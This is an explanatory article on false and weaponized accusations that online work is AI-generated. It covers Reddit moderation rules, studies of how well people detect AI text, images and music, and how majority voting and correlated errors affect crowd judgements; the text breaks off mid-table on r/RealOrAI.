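# False and malicious accusations when crowds police suspected AI-generated content

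## What do crowds do when they suspect that something was made by AI?

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images and music on request, became widely available to the public in 2022. The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened up between April and August, and the chatbot ChatGPT followed at the end of the year. People soon began posting the output on sites built around human work, sometimes labelled as AI-generated and sometimes presented as their own work. Readers, fellow artists and volunteer moderators started looking for unlabelled AI content and calling it out.

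An accusation is a public or private claim that a person's work or account is AI-generated. Some accusations are correct, some are made against people who wrote or drew all of the work themselves, and some come from accusers who mainly want to hurt the person they accuse.

Much of the evidence on this comes from Reddit, a site divided into user-run forums (subreddits), each with its own rules and unpaid moderators. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) counted accusations there. The researchers listed 140 art subreddits, obtained archives for 57 of them, and used a language model to classify the relevant comments up to the end of 2023. The model identified 7,322 comments, on 4,375 posts, claiming that AI had made the posted image. Even in 2022 and 2023, only 0.49% of image posts had an author who admitted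 using AI or a commenter who alleged it. On 87% of the suspected posts, the commenter brought up AI before the poster had mentioned it.

Matatov and colleagues did not try to check which accusations were true, so their counts don't show how often the accusations were wrong. The counts are also approximate, because the model matched human labels on only 84% of a test sample of such comments. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2023.

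### Why communities restrict AI work

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI content in the summer of 2023 and asked why they objected to it. Nine complained about quality. On r/AskHistorians, where volunteers answer history questions at length, AI answers included fake citations that made errors look well researched. Ten said that human authorship was the point of their community. r/WritingPrompts, for example, exists so that writers can practise, which they don't do by typing a prompt into ChatGPT. A moderator of the photography forum r/itookapicture cared more about honesty and didn't mind AI "as long as it is not being used deceptively". People who pass off generated pictures as photographs get praise and advice for photographs they didn't take.

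The volume of AI-generated posts also makes work for moderators. An r/AskHistorians moderator said that Reddit's own staff had to deal with an attack by automated accounts using ChatGPT. Other accounts post in bulk to collect "karma", the reputation points that some forums require before a user may post. Even a single well-meant AI answer takes longer to check than to produce, because the moderator has to read all of it.

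Some communities have responded with written rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, compared 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808, which is still only 1.2% of them. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. Of the 4,458 rules in their 2024 collection, 55% ban AI content outright, 24% ban it with exceptions and 18% call for disclosure, with some overlap. The most common stated reasons are low quality, inauthenticity and low effort, each in 11 to 13% of the rules. The shares for all the reasons they coded add up to 57%, so more than two in five rules give no reason. Members then have to guess what the moderators were worried about, which matters in borderline cases.

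Outside Reddit, eighteen communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange had also banned AI content by April 2023, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026). A few forums take the opposite approach. For example, *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) notes that r/aiArt forbids members to question whether an image came from an AI tool.

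### From suspicion to sanction

Suppose a painter posts a digital picture of a knight to a large art subreddit that bans AI images.

Any viewer can become suspicious, and it tends to happen quickly. In the forums that Matatov and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the suspected posts drew their first accusation within an hour. Popular posts seem more likely to be accused. Matatov and colleagues half-jokingly propose "Botwin's Law": the more discussion or exposure an item gets, the more likely someone is to suspect AI. This is partly because more viewers means more chances for one of them to object. Accusing comments also became more negative during 2023. Between the first and last quarters, the negative share rose from 39% to 42% in subreddits that ban AI, and from 28% to 51% in subreddits whose rules don't mention it.

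A viewer who suspects that a picture was made by AI can comment under it, where the painter and everybody else can read the accusation, or flag it, which means sending a complaint to the platform or a moderator through a reporting tool. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people with experience of flagging and found large gaps in their understanding of how platforms evaluate flags. YouTube, for instance, thanked them in a pop-up but told them nothing about the outcome. The reporting categories can also fit suspected AI content badly. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published policies of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025. Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, told users to report suspected AI text as plagiarism, while TikTok had them report undisclosed AI content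 under the same heading as harmful deepfakes.

Facebook and TikTok rely mainly on software and paid staff to review flags, while on Reddit volunteer moderators review them in a list called the "modqueue". The queue also holds posts caught by Reddit's spam filter and by AutoModerator, a program that checks posts against patterns the moderators have set. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about the queue. One said it usually held fewer than 150 items and took under ten minutes to clear, which is four seconds per item at the upper end of both figures.

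Four seconds may be enough to judge spam but not the knight, and moderators generally know this. Most surveyed moderators regularly leave the queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions. Of the fifteen moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed, twelve look for telltale patterns in the content and six check the account, for example for a sudden change in writing style. Six paste posts into a detector, software that estimates whether content is AI-generated, but don't trust it much. One r/WritingPrompts moderator had tried a detector that marked every poem as AI.

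Some moderators described being careful about false accusations. On r/explainlikeimfive, moderators may watch an account for a while before acting, and a moderator of r/changemyview said the team always tries to talk to the user. These are the moderators' own accounts. Lloyd and colleagues add that most of the moderators were confident in their methods and unaware of any potential bias.

If the moderator decides against the painter, they usually remove the picture and may also ban the painter. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* describes art forums that immediately remove even partly AI-made work and may permanently ban the person who posted it. Large platforms more often attach a label. Thirteen of the 40 that Gao and colleagues examine say they label AI content automatically, so software makes the decision.

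The painter can appeal by writing to the subreddit's moderators, the same team that removed the picture. Automatic labels are harder to appeal. Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that describe an appeal for human work mislabelled as AI, and TikTok tells users that they cannot remove an automatic label.

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the friction has continued. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people about question-and-answer communities, interviewed 11 users and reviewed how the platforms had responded to AI. They cite users who say that moderators wrongly deleted their answers under the new AI policies. Their participants were confident that they could recognise AI text. Pang and colleagues speculate that the most active members favour the strictest rules, while occasional visitors would accept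 good content whatever its origin. If that's right, the people who flag and review posts are less tolerant of AI than the audience they act for.

Some communities have a process for examining suspicions. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes r/RealOrAI, a subreddit for judging suspect media together. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) documents a practice in Chinese art-commission circles in which the accused may draw live on a stream, with money at stake and a vote at the end. An accusation in a book review may stay on the page without ever being examined.

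### Four possible outcomes

A crowd can judge a post to be AI-generated or not, and can be right or wrong either way, so there are four possible outcomes. Here are invented counts for a forum that judges 1,000 posts.

| | Judged AI-generated | Judged human-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really AI-generated | 70 (correct accusations) | 30 (missed) | 100 |
| Really human-made | 90 (false positives) | 810 (rightly left alone) | 900 |
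| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight out of the table:

- The base rate is the share of all the judged work that really is AI-generated: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of the AI-generated work that the crowd correctly identifies: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- The false positive rate is the share of the human work that the crowd judges to be AI-generated: 90 of 900, or 10%.
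- Precision is the share of accusations that are correct: 70 of 160, or about 44%.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. On this forum, only 10% of human posts are falsely accused of being AI-generated, yet more than half of all accused posts are human-made because human posts outnumber AI posts nine to one.

In a real forum, nobody can see the whole table. The 4,375 suspected posts in Matatov and colleagues' data correspond to the 160 at the foot of the first column, but there is no way to tell which suspicions were right. The missed posts are even harder to count. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues that the team removes the obvious cases, "but there has to be a lot that we're missing". The moderator had no way to check this guess about recall.

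### Mistaken and weaponized accusations

The 90 false positives don't show why people made them. A mistaken accusation is a false one made in good faith. Accusations can rarely be proven false, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) found two clear cases among 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books. One reviewer in 2024 called most of a 2018 book AI-generated, and another in 2025 wrote that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. Both books were published before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 reviews that expressed real suspicion of AI authorship, seven gave no evidence. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" has become a way to call a book generic or shallow. Reviewers who use the term this way may not mean it literally, but the accusation still appears beside the author's name.

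A weaponized accusation is one that somebody makes to harm, silence or discredit the target, whether or not the accuser believes it. It can be true. For example, someone who wants to ruin a competitor might correctly accuse them of using a generated image. The moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that users accuse each other of posting AI-written comments, and counted this as incivility. The accusation may appeal to users because it lets them dismiss an opponent without answering the argument.

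People were already misusing reporting tools in other disputes. Zhang and colleagues cite research on gamers who flagged teammates they blamed for a defeat, and a case on the Chinese platform Weibo in which celebrities' fans organised mass reporting (coordinated flagging to get a person's content or account removed) of posts that criticised their idols.

A single campaign can contain both weaponized and mistaken accusations. Suppose another illustrator knows that the knight is hand-painted, but posts a misleading comparison with some AI images and asks followers to report the picture. Three hundred do, nearly all of them believing that it is AI-generated. A moderator reading the reports has no obvious way to tell the one weaponized accusation from the roughly three hundred mistaken ones. Working out the illustrator's motive would not settle whether the picture was AI-generated, because malicious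 accusers are sometimes right.

### When the answer is "partly"

Plenty of work falls between the table's two categories, AI-generated and human-made. The moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed differed on how much AI use they would accept. One from r/AskHistorians was happy for a historian to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it. One from r/changemyview would accept a post in the user's own words, "just sort of juiced up by ChatGPT". r/WritingPrompts allows no AI at all, and its moderator rejected the objection that this is like banning spellcheckers.

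Platforms also disagree about what counts as AI-generated. Only nine of the 40 in Gao and colleagues' sample explicitly define AI-generated content or related terms. TikTok's definition covers images, video and audio that AI has "generated or modified", while Pixiv, a Japanese art site, reserves the term for work in which AI does "all or most" of the production.

Now suppose the painter drew the knight by hand and let an AI tool fill in the sky. The picture is AI-generated by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's. A subreddit that bans partly generated work wouldn't allow it, but the painter may not have known that, because most rules are vague on the point. Of the rules that Lloyd and colleagues analysed, 54% mention generating or creating with AI, and only 16% mention assisting, editing or enhancing. Someone who reads "no AI-generated images" could honestly think the rule allows a hand-drawn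 picture with an AI-generated sky.

In such a case the accuser and the accused may agree on all the facts but disagree about the rule. Provenance evidence, meaning evidence of where a work came from or how it was made, such as drafts or a screen recording, will show how the sky got there but not whether it was allowed. If the moderators later decide to allow small AI-generated background elements, the knight moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one, and a correct accusation becomes a false positive even though the picture hasn't changed.

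## How well can one person recognise AI-generated work?

Unlike forum moderators, experimenters can tell which judgements are right, because they pick the human work and generate the AI work themselves. They show people a mixture of the two and ask which is which. If half the items are AI-generated, someone guessing will be right about 50% of the time. Most people in these experiments score between 50% and 65%, whether judging text, pictures or sound.

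Some people are far better at recognising AI-generated text, mainly those who use chatbots for their own writing. The best evidence about them is from early 2025 and covers models that are now obsolete, so it's less clear how well these people would do today.

### Ordinary readers and subject experts

Dibia summarises the older research on text. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judging self-presentations (texts such as dating profiles and job applications) were right 50 to 52% of the time. Readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. These studies used models that are now several generations old.

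Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to help much. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a 2025 test in which 63 university lecturers judged academic writing. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so they misjudged more than a third of the human texts. In another 2025 test, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice on mental health from advice by experts.

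Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude that people cannot tell AI-generated news from human writing. Participants rated news fragments on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and the average ratings for human and AI text were almost the same. This evidence is weaker than it looks. About 98% of the fragments were AI-generated, so the average for human text probably rests on around fifty judgements. The totals are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people judging at least five fragments each would have made more than 5,000 judgements, but the paper reports 2,318. Although the paper is from 2026, the newest model in it is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

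### Five people who could tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran a more careful test. They took 150 non-fiction articles, all under 1,000 words, from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had a model write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers judged the articles in rounds of 60, half human and half AI. For each article, readers gave a verdict and a confidence rating, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and explained their reasoning in a paragraph.

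Four of the readers rarely or never used chatbots, or used them only for things other than writing. In the first round, they flagged an average of 57% of the AI-generated articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human-written ones.

A fifth reader, who edited chatbot output every day, was nearly perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well. In the first round, these five "experts" averaged 93% recall with a false positive rate of about 3%. They had no training and weren't told which articles they had got wrong.

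After the first round, the five experts went on to four harder ones. The second round used a model from a different company, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third, the AI articles were also paraphrased, a common way to evade detectors. The fourth used o1-Pro, an OpenAI model released during the experiments. For the fifth, the researchers paid the experts to write down the clues they looked for, compiled these into a guidebook, and instructed o1-Pro to write articles that would get past a reader using it, a kind of disguise called "humanizing".

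| Source of the AI articles | Recall of individual experts | False positive rate of individual experts | Majority vote: recall | Majority vote: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87–97% | 0–7% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80–100% | 0–30% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 87–100% | 0–10% | 100% | 0% |
| o1-Pro | 17–100% | 0–10% | 97% | 0% |
| o1-Pro, humanized | 0–100% | 0–23% | 100% | 0% |

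The majority vote of the five was right on 299 of the 300 articles. It mislabelled one o1-Pro article as human-written and none of the 150 human articles as AI-generated. With a sample of that size, the vote's false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence.

A forum commenter is only one reader, though, and the individual experts' results varied much more. One expert wrongly accused nine of the 30 human authors in the Claude round. Another caught only five of the 30 plain o1-Pro articles and none of the humanized ones. Over all five rounds, individual false positive rates ranged from 1% to 12%.

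There are other reasons not to expect this performance from people online. The experts were paid to read professionally edited journalism slowly and justify every verdict. A moderator with four seconds per item is doing a different task, and Russell and colleagues say the experts' manual review can't scale to forum moderation.

It's also uncertain whether frequent chatbot use made the difference. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 Czech speakers and found no significant link between how often they used AI and how well they did. But the passages were only about 100 words long, which leaves fewer clues. The study also asked about AI use in general, and casual uses such as asking for recipes may not teach people what editing chatbot prose for a living does.

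### Has the expert advantage lasted?

Newer models have since replaced all those in Russell and colleagues' test, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the models of 2026. The closest recent experiment is in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026), where one student judged 120 introductions to linguistics papers. Sixty were the published originals, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 had written the other sixty for the same papers. The student was right about 108 of them, or 90%.

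Before starting, the student received a guide to the usual structure of an introduction, which sets out the topic, points to a gap in earlier research and then presents the new study. They also received a summary of how the models tend to handle this structure. For instance, the models nearly always included all three steps, while 28% of the human authors left one out. The student cited argument structure as a reason for 118 of the 120 verdicts and writing style for only 15.

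The reported figures imply that the student caught 54 of the 60 AI introductions and wrongly flagged six of the 60 human ones as AI, a false positive rate of 10%. Half of the AI introductions came from a prompt that explained the three steps. The student caught all 30 of these but only 24 of the 30 from a plain prompt, apparently because explaining the steps made the model's writing more rigid.

A well-briefed reader can still be good at recognising text from a recent model. But this result comes from one reader who had notes on how these models write in this one genre, and most people who suspect that a Reddit post is AI-generated have nothing similar.

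The evidence from fiction is less encouraging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers to compare short passages in the style of well-known authors, without saying which were AI-generated. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the writers preferred the human passage 83% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on an author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. These percentages measure preference rather than recognition, but in interviews afterwards many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

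*Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study in which ordinary readers also struggled to tell AI stories from human ones. They often rated the AI versions higher until they learned that AI had written them.

Experienced readers can probably still recognise a lot of text pasted straight from a chatbot, but they are much less likely to recognise the output of a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular author. Fine-tuning also defeats detection software. *StoryScope* (2026) cites a result in which fine-tuning cut the detection rate for AI creative writing from 97% to 3%. Software can still detect ordinary AI prose, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that the leading chatbots now identify it about as well as specialised detectors.

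### Pictures

The "Real or Not" study, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), is by far the largest test of individuals. It used data from an online game that showed players 15 images, one at a time, from a pool of about 350 real photographs and 700 generated images. In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, and 62% were right.

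Even the 62% score overstates the players' ability, because two thirds of the images they saw were AI-generated and answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The players recognised 63% of the AI images. Combined with their overall score, this suggests that they called roughly 40% of the real photographs AI-generated.

Players did best with pictures of people, at about 65% according to Mynavi News (2025), and worst with landscapes and city scenes, at about 59%. Roca and colleagues think this is because people are good at reading faces and notice when something looks wrong. However, players were right less than half the time about faces from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator whose output looks like amateur snapshots. They also scored below 50% on real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object. Pictures like the knight with the generated sky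 may be hard to judge for the same reason, since most of the picture is human work.

Newer generators have replaced those used in the game, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. In 2025, Roca and colleagues already expected that their result overstated how well people could recognise AI-generated images by then.

Results from other image tests vary widely. Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test* (2025) describes research in which people were right about five images out of six, and did better the longer they looked. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports 54% accuracy, but Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, and the 165 participants spent an average of seven seconds on each. The choice of images and the viewing time could explain much of the gap, so no single percentage describes how well people recognise AI-generated images. Someone scrolling through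 a feed is closer to Pavão's conditions.

The sensitivity of a scene may also affect how well people recognise AI images. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) had one group judge everyday scenes and another judge more sensitive ones. The first group recognised 58% of the AI images and the second 40%. Yet when asked what they would choose if they couldn't decide, 70% of the first group and 89% of the second said "AI". People who say they lean towards suspicion can evidently still miss most AI images.

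### Music and voices

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, played people pairs of songs, one made by humans and one by the AI music service Suno. They took the Suno songs from Reddit, where users had posted them between July 2023 and February 2025, and the human songs from a 2019 collection, which predates such services. After excluding anyone who failed an attention check or already knew a song, they had 308 listeners.

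When listeners picked one song of a pair as the AI-generated one, they were right 60% of the time. They scored 53%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, when the two songs were chosen at random, and 66% when the songs were very similar. A close comparison seems to make the differences audible. This makes online accusations less reliable, because people there usually hear a suspect song by itself. Listeners could also answer that both songs were AI-generated, and they did so a fifth of the time, although one of the songs was always human.

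Experience helped listeners recognise AI-generated songs. The odds of a right answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for over ten years as for those with less than a year of practice. They were about 2.4 times as high for people who already knew of AI music services as for those who didn't. Listeners who mentioned the vocals or technical aspects of the sound also did better. The AI songs came from early versions of Suno, so current ones may be harder to recognise.

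*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues that used voices cloned with a commercial system. Listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. When they heard a clone and the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.

### Why the usual clues mislead

A clue is only useful if it turns up more often in AI work than in human work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of chatbot articles and 60% of newspaper articles have a formal, neutral tone. Somebody who labels every formal article as AI-generated will catch most of the chatbot articles, but will also mislabel 60% of the newspaper articles. Writers who are especially formal will be falsely accused more often than others.

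The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' first round attributed neutral writing to AI, which produced many of their false positives, and treated any fancy word as suspicious. They also believed that humans write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite is true. The Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' experiment similarly expected AI writing to be stiff and clumsy. Without feedback, their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when they found the human passage easier to read. When the AI passage read better, they tended to think a human had written it.

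The experts' clues were more specific. They cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, usually words that chatbots overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They cited sentence structure in 36%, for example lists of exactly three things or the pattern "it's not just this, it's this". They also noticed when every person quoted in an article talked the same way. One expert spotted that the people in AI articles had predictable names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones included an Emily or a Sarah.

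Even good clues can mislead. When the experts mistook human writing for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "delve". Clues also stop working when models change. The expert who missed the o1-Pro articles took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-Pro used both often.

Dashes are an even clearer example of a clue whose meaning changed. Russell and colleagues' experts counted them as a sign of human writing because the AI articles mostly avoided them. Dashes later became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT, and then *StoryScope* notes that GPT-5.4 used considerably fewer of them. Anyone who kept relying on what they first learned about dashes would later have been wrong.

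Early image generators often drew hands badly, so an extra finger used to be decent evidence that a picture was AI-generated. Newer generators make this mistake less often, and human artists have always struggled with hands, so a malformed hand is now more likely to be a human artist's work than it was in 2022.

A polished look also misleads people. Roca and colleagues suggest that people now associate AI with an over-refined studio look. Only three images in the game were misjudged by more than 80% of players, and all three were real photographs. Players did worst on a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6% believed was real. The light was unusual, and a fast shutter made the helicopter's rotor blades seem frozen.

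Looking for a work's source avoids these problems, but few people do it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* reports that 70% of the reasoning in r/RealOrAI comments is about how the item looks or sounds and only 4% is about where it came from.

### Confidence and practice

Confident accusers are not necessarily reliable. In Russell and colleagues' test, non-experts did little better than guessing but rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Experts were right over 90% of the time in the same round, yet their average confidence was only slightly higher, at 4.39. The experts became less confident in the harder humanized round, where they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest possible rating.

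Milička and colleagues showed each participant 17 pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair written by a human and the other by GPT-4o, and asked them to pick the human one. About half the participants learned the answer after each pair, and the rest only at the end. In the group without feedback, the people who were most certain made the most errors. At the top of the seven-point confidence scale, they were right less than half the time. They also answered faster when they felt sure. A quick and certain accusation may therefore come from someone consistently applying a wrong rule.

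Feedback largely fixed this. Participants who were told the answer each time averaged 65% correct, against 55% for the others, and their odds of being right rose by about 5% with every pair. They were also most accurate when they were most confident. A few people in the group without feedback were wrong nearly every time, but no one in the feedback group was, presumably because people dropped bad rules once they saw them fail.

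Other attempts at training have had mixed results. Dibia cites an experiment in which training raised accuracy on text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, to only about 55%. Pavão's participants improved little when they played again. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, as people tired and increasingly answered "fake". If that pattern is real, it matters for moderators working through a long queue, but it comes from the same data, whose totals are inconsistent.

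Milička and colleagues' result is the most encouraging of these, but it depends on people finding out whether they were right, and most accusers online never do. The author denies the accusation, the moderators remove the post or leave it up, and the accuser keeps using the same rules. r/RealOrAI is a rare exception, because on some of its posts the submitter already knows the answer and a bot reveals it after twelve hours.

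## Does pooling many judgements correct individual mistakes?

Dozens of people on a forum may look at a suspect picture, and if they make different mistakes, the mistakes should partly cancel out. In Russell and colleagues' test, the majority of the five experts was right about 299 of 300 articles, even though some of them did badly on their own.

Online crowds also benefit from pooling their judgements, but much less than one would expect from their size. Many platforms collect complaints instead of holding a vote, and the number of complaints is a poor guide to what most viewers think.

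### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet studied how often a majority is right when a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that their judgements are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the members to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

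For example, take five independent judges who are each right 66% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.66³ × 0.34² = 33.2%
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.66⁴ × 0.34 = 32.3%
- All five right: 0.66⁵ = 12.5%

(The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which judges are right.) The total is 78%, so five mediocre judges together are more accurate than one. Twenty-five such judges would be right about 95% of the time, and 101 would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

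Pooling many judgements corrects individual mistakes only if people are right more often than not about the item in front of them and make their mistakes independently. Both assumptions often fail in online crowds, so false accusations can remain a problem even on popular posts.

### When most people misread the same picture

The photograph of American troops in Afghanistan from the "Real or Not" game is an extreme case. A random player has only a 12.6% chance of recognising it as real. The chance that a majority vote gets it right is 1.6% with five players and practically zero with 25. Because each player is likely to be wrong, adding players makes the majority more likely to be wrong, which is the reverse of the theorem's usual result.

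Few photographs are that misleading, but *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports milder cases. Visitors to a public website recognised real photographs as real 74% of the time on average, but the rate for individual photographs ranged from 28% to 92%. A majority vote by five people on the hardest photograph would be right only about 14% of the time.

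An average accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee that voting helps on any particular picture. A later version of the theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for items that mislead most people. As the group grows, its accuracy levels off at the share of items that most people judge correctly, plus half the share on which people are evenly split.

More than 2,500 people played an online quiz run by Sightengine, a company that sells detection software. The quiz had 150 images, half of them real. Players were right 71% of the time on average, but the majority was right on 90% of the images. A majority vote would have been much more accurate than a typical player, but it would still have failed on about 15 images, and more players wouldn't have helped. These are the company's own numbers, and the result depends heavily on which images it picked. Pavão also found that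 some images were consistently more deceptive than others. Players there did little better than guessing, and pooling votes helps much less when that happens.

Voting can even make a crowd less accurate overall. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, paid people to judge 96 videos, 24 of them authentic and 72 with manipulated sound, pictures or both. Half came from a collection of clips about seven seconds long, and half from a collection of clips about a minute long. Ten people judged each video, and a tie counted as "authentic".

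| | Individual judgements | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic videos called manipulated (both collections) | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| Manipulated videos missed, short clips | 54.7% | 72.2% |
| Manipulated videos missed, longer clips | 36.7% | 44.4% |

On the short clips, individual judgements were right about 53% of the time, but the majority vote was right only 44% of the time. This was mainly because most viewers took most of the manipulated clips for authentic and outvoted the minority who had noticed something. The rule for ties also accounts for some of the extra misses.

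The vote did reduce false accusations, though. It cut the false positive rate by more than half, but there were only 24 authentic videos, of which it misjudged two. Soprano and colleagues also tried giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos. This caught more of the manipulated videos but raised the false positive rate to 25% on the short clips and 17% on the longer ones.

A majority vote tends to exaggerate whatever lean the crowd already has. These viewers leaned towards "authentic", so pooling their votes protected people who had posted genuine content. If a crowd leaned towards "AI", pooling would expose more of those people to false accusations.

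### When judges share their mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people's judgements may not be independent even if they never talk to each other, because the same things can mislead them. They may all see the same badly compressed copy of a picture, or have read the same article about dashes as a sign of AI writing. This may have happened in the video experiment, where the instructions didn't remind people to turn on their sound before the first clip. Several of them may have missed the same fake voice because their sound was off.

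Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*. Here it is 0 if one judge's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if the judges always make the same mistakes. There is a standard formula for how many independent judges a correlated group is worth. If a single judgement has variance *v* (a measure of how much it fluctuates), the average of *n* independent judgements has variance *v*/*n*. If each pair of judges has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger:

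*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Setting this equal to *v* divided by an "effective number" of judges, and solving for that number, gives:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 judges and *r* = 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/*r*, which here is 5.

| Actual judges | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
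| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

If judges' mistakes are even weakly correlated, most members of a large crowd add little new information. After the first ten or so judges, adding people who think differently helps more than simply adding more people.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine AI models were on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The average correlation was 0.39 on the main set of questions, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

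People did better on the same questions. Kohli estimates that ten human judges gave as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. This probably overstates their independence, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so any mistake that most people shared was counted as the right answer. The questions also had nothing to do with recognising AI content.

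*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the effective number describes how much the average judgement fluctuates, but doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right. That depends on why the judges are correlated.

In a hypothetical forum, 101 members are each right 66% of the time. On one post in five, they all copy the same member, and on the rest they judge independently, so the correlation between any two members being right is 0.2. The majority is right 66% of the time when everybody copies and almost always otherwise, or about 93% of the time overall.

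Now suppose that nobody copies, but half the posts are easy and half are slightly misleading. Members are right about 87% of the easy ones and 45% of the misleading ones. They still average 66%, and the correlation is still about 0.2. But the majority is right about nearly all the easy posts and only about 16% of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 58%, lower than a single member's.

Each forum has 101 judges who are "worth about five", and one of the forums would do better without voting. Misleading posts are probably the more serious problem for accusations of AI use, because people look for the same clues and some human work happens to have them.

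### What happened on r/RealOrAI

The best evidence on an actual online community comes from r/RealOrAI, where anyone who says a submitted image, video or recording is AI-generated must give a reason.

Submitters label a post "HELP" if they don't know whether the content is AI-generated, and "GUESS" if they do know and want to test the community. Nobody may give away the answer in the comments on a "GUESS" post, and a bot asks the submitter for it in a private message. After twelve hours the bot summarises the community's opinion as a score between 0 (everyone thinks it's real) and 1 (everyone thinks it's AI), and publishes the true answer if the submitter has supplied one.

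Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*, collected 898 GUESS posts from the bot's first year. Submitters supplied an answer for 329 of them, and 285 of those also had enough comments to be scored. Elmas counted a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI".

| | Community said AI | Community said real | Total |
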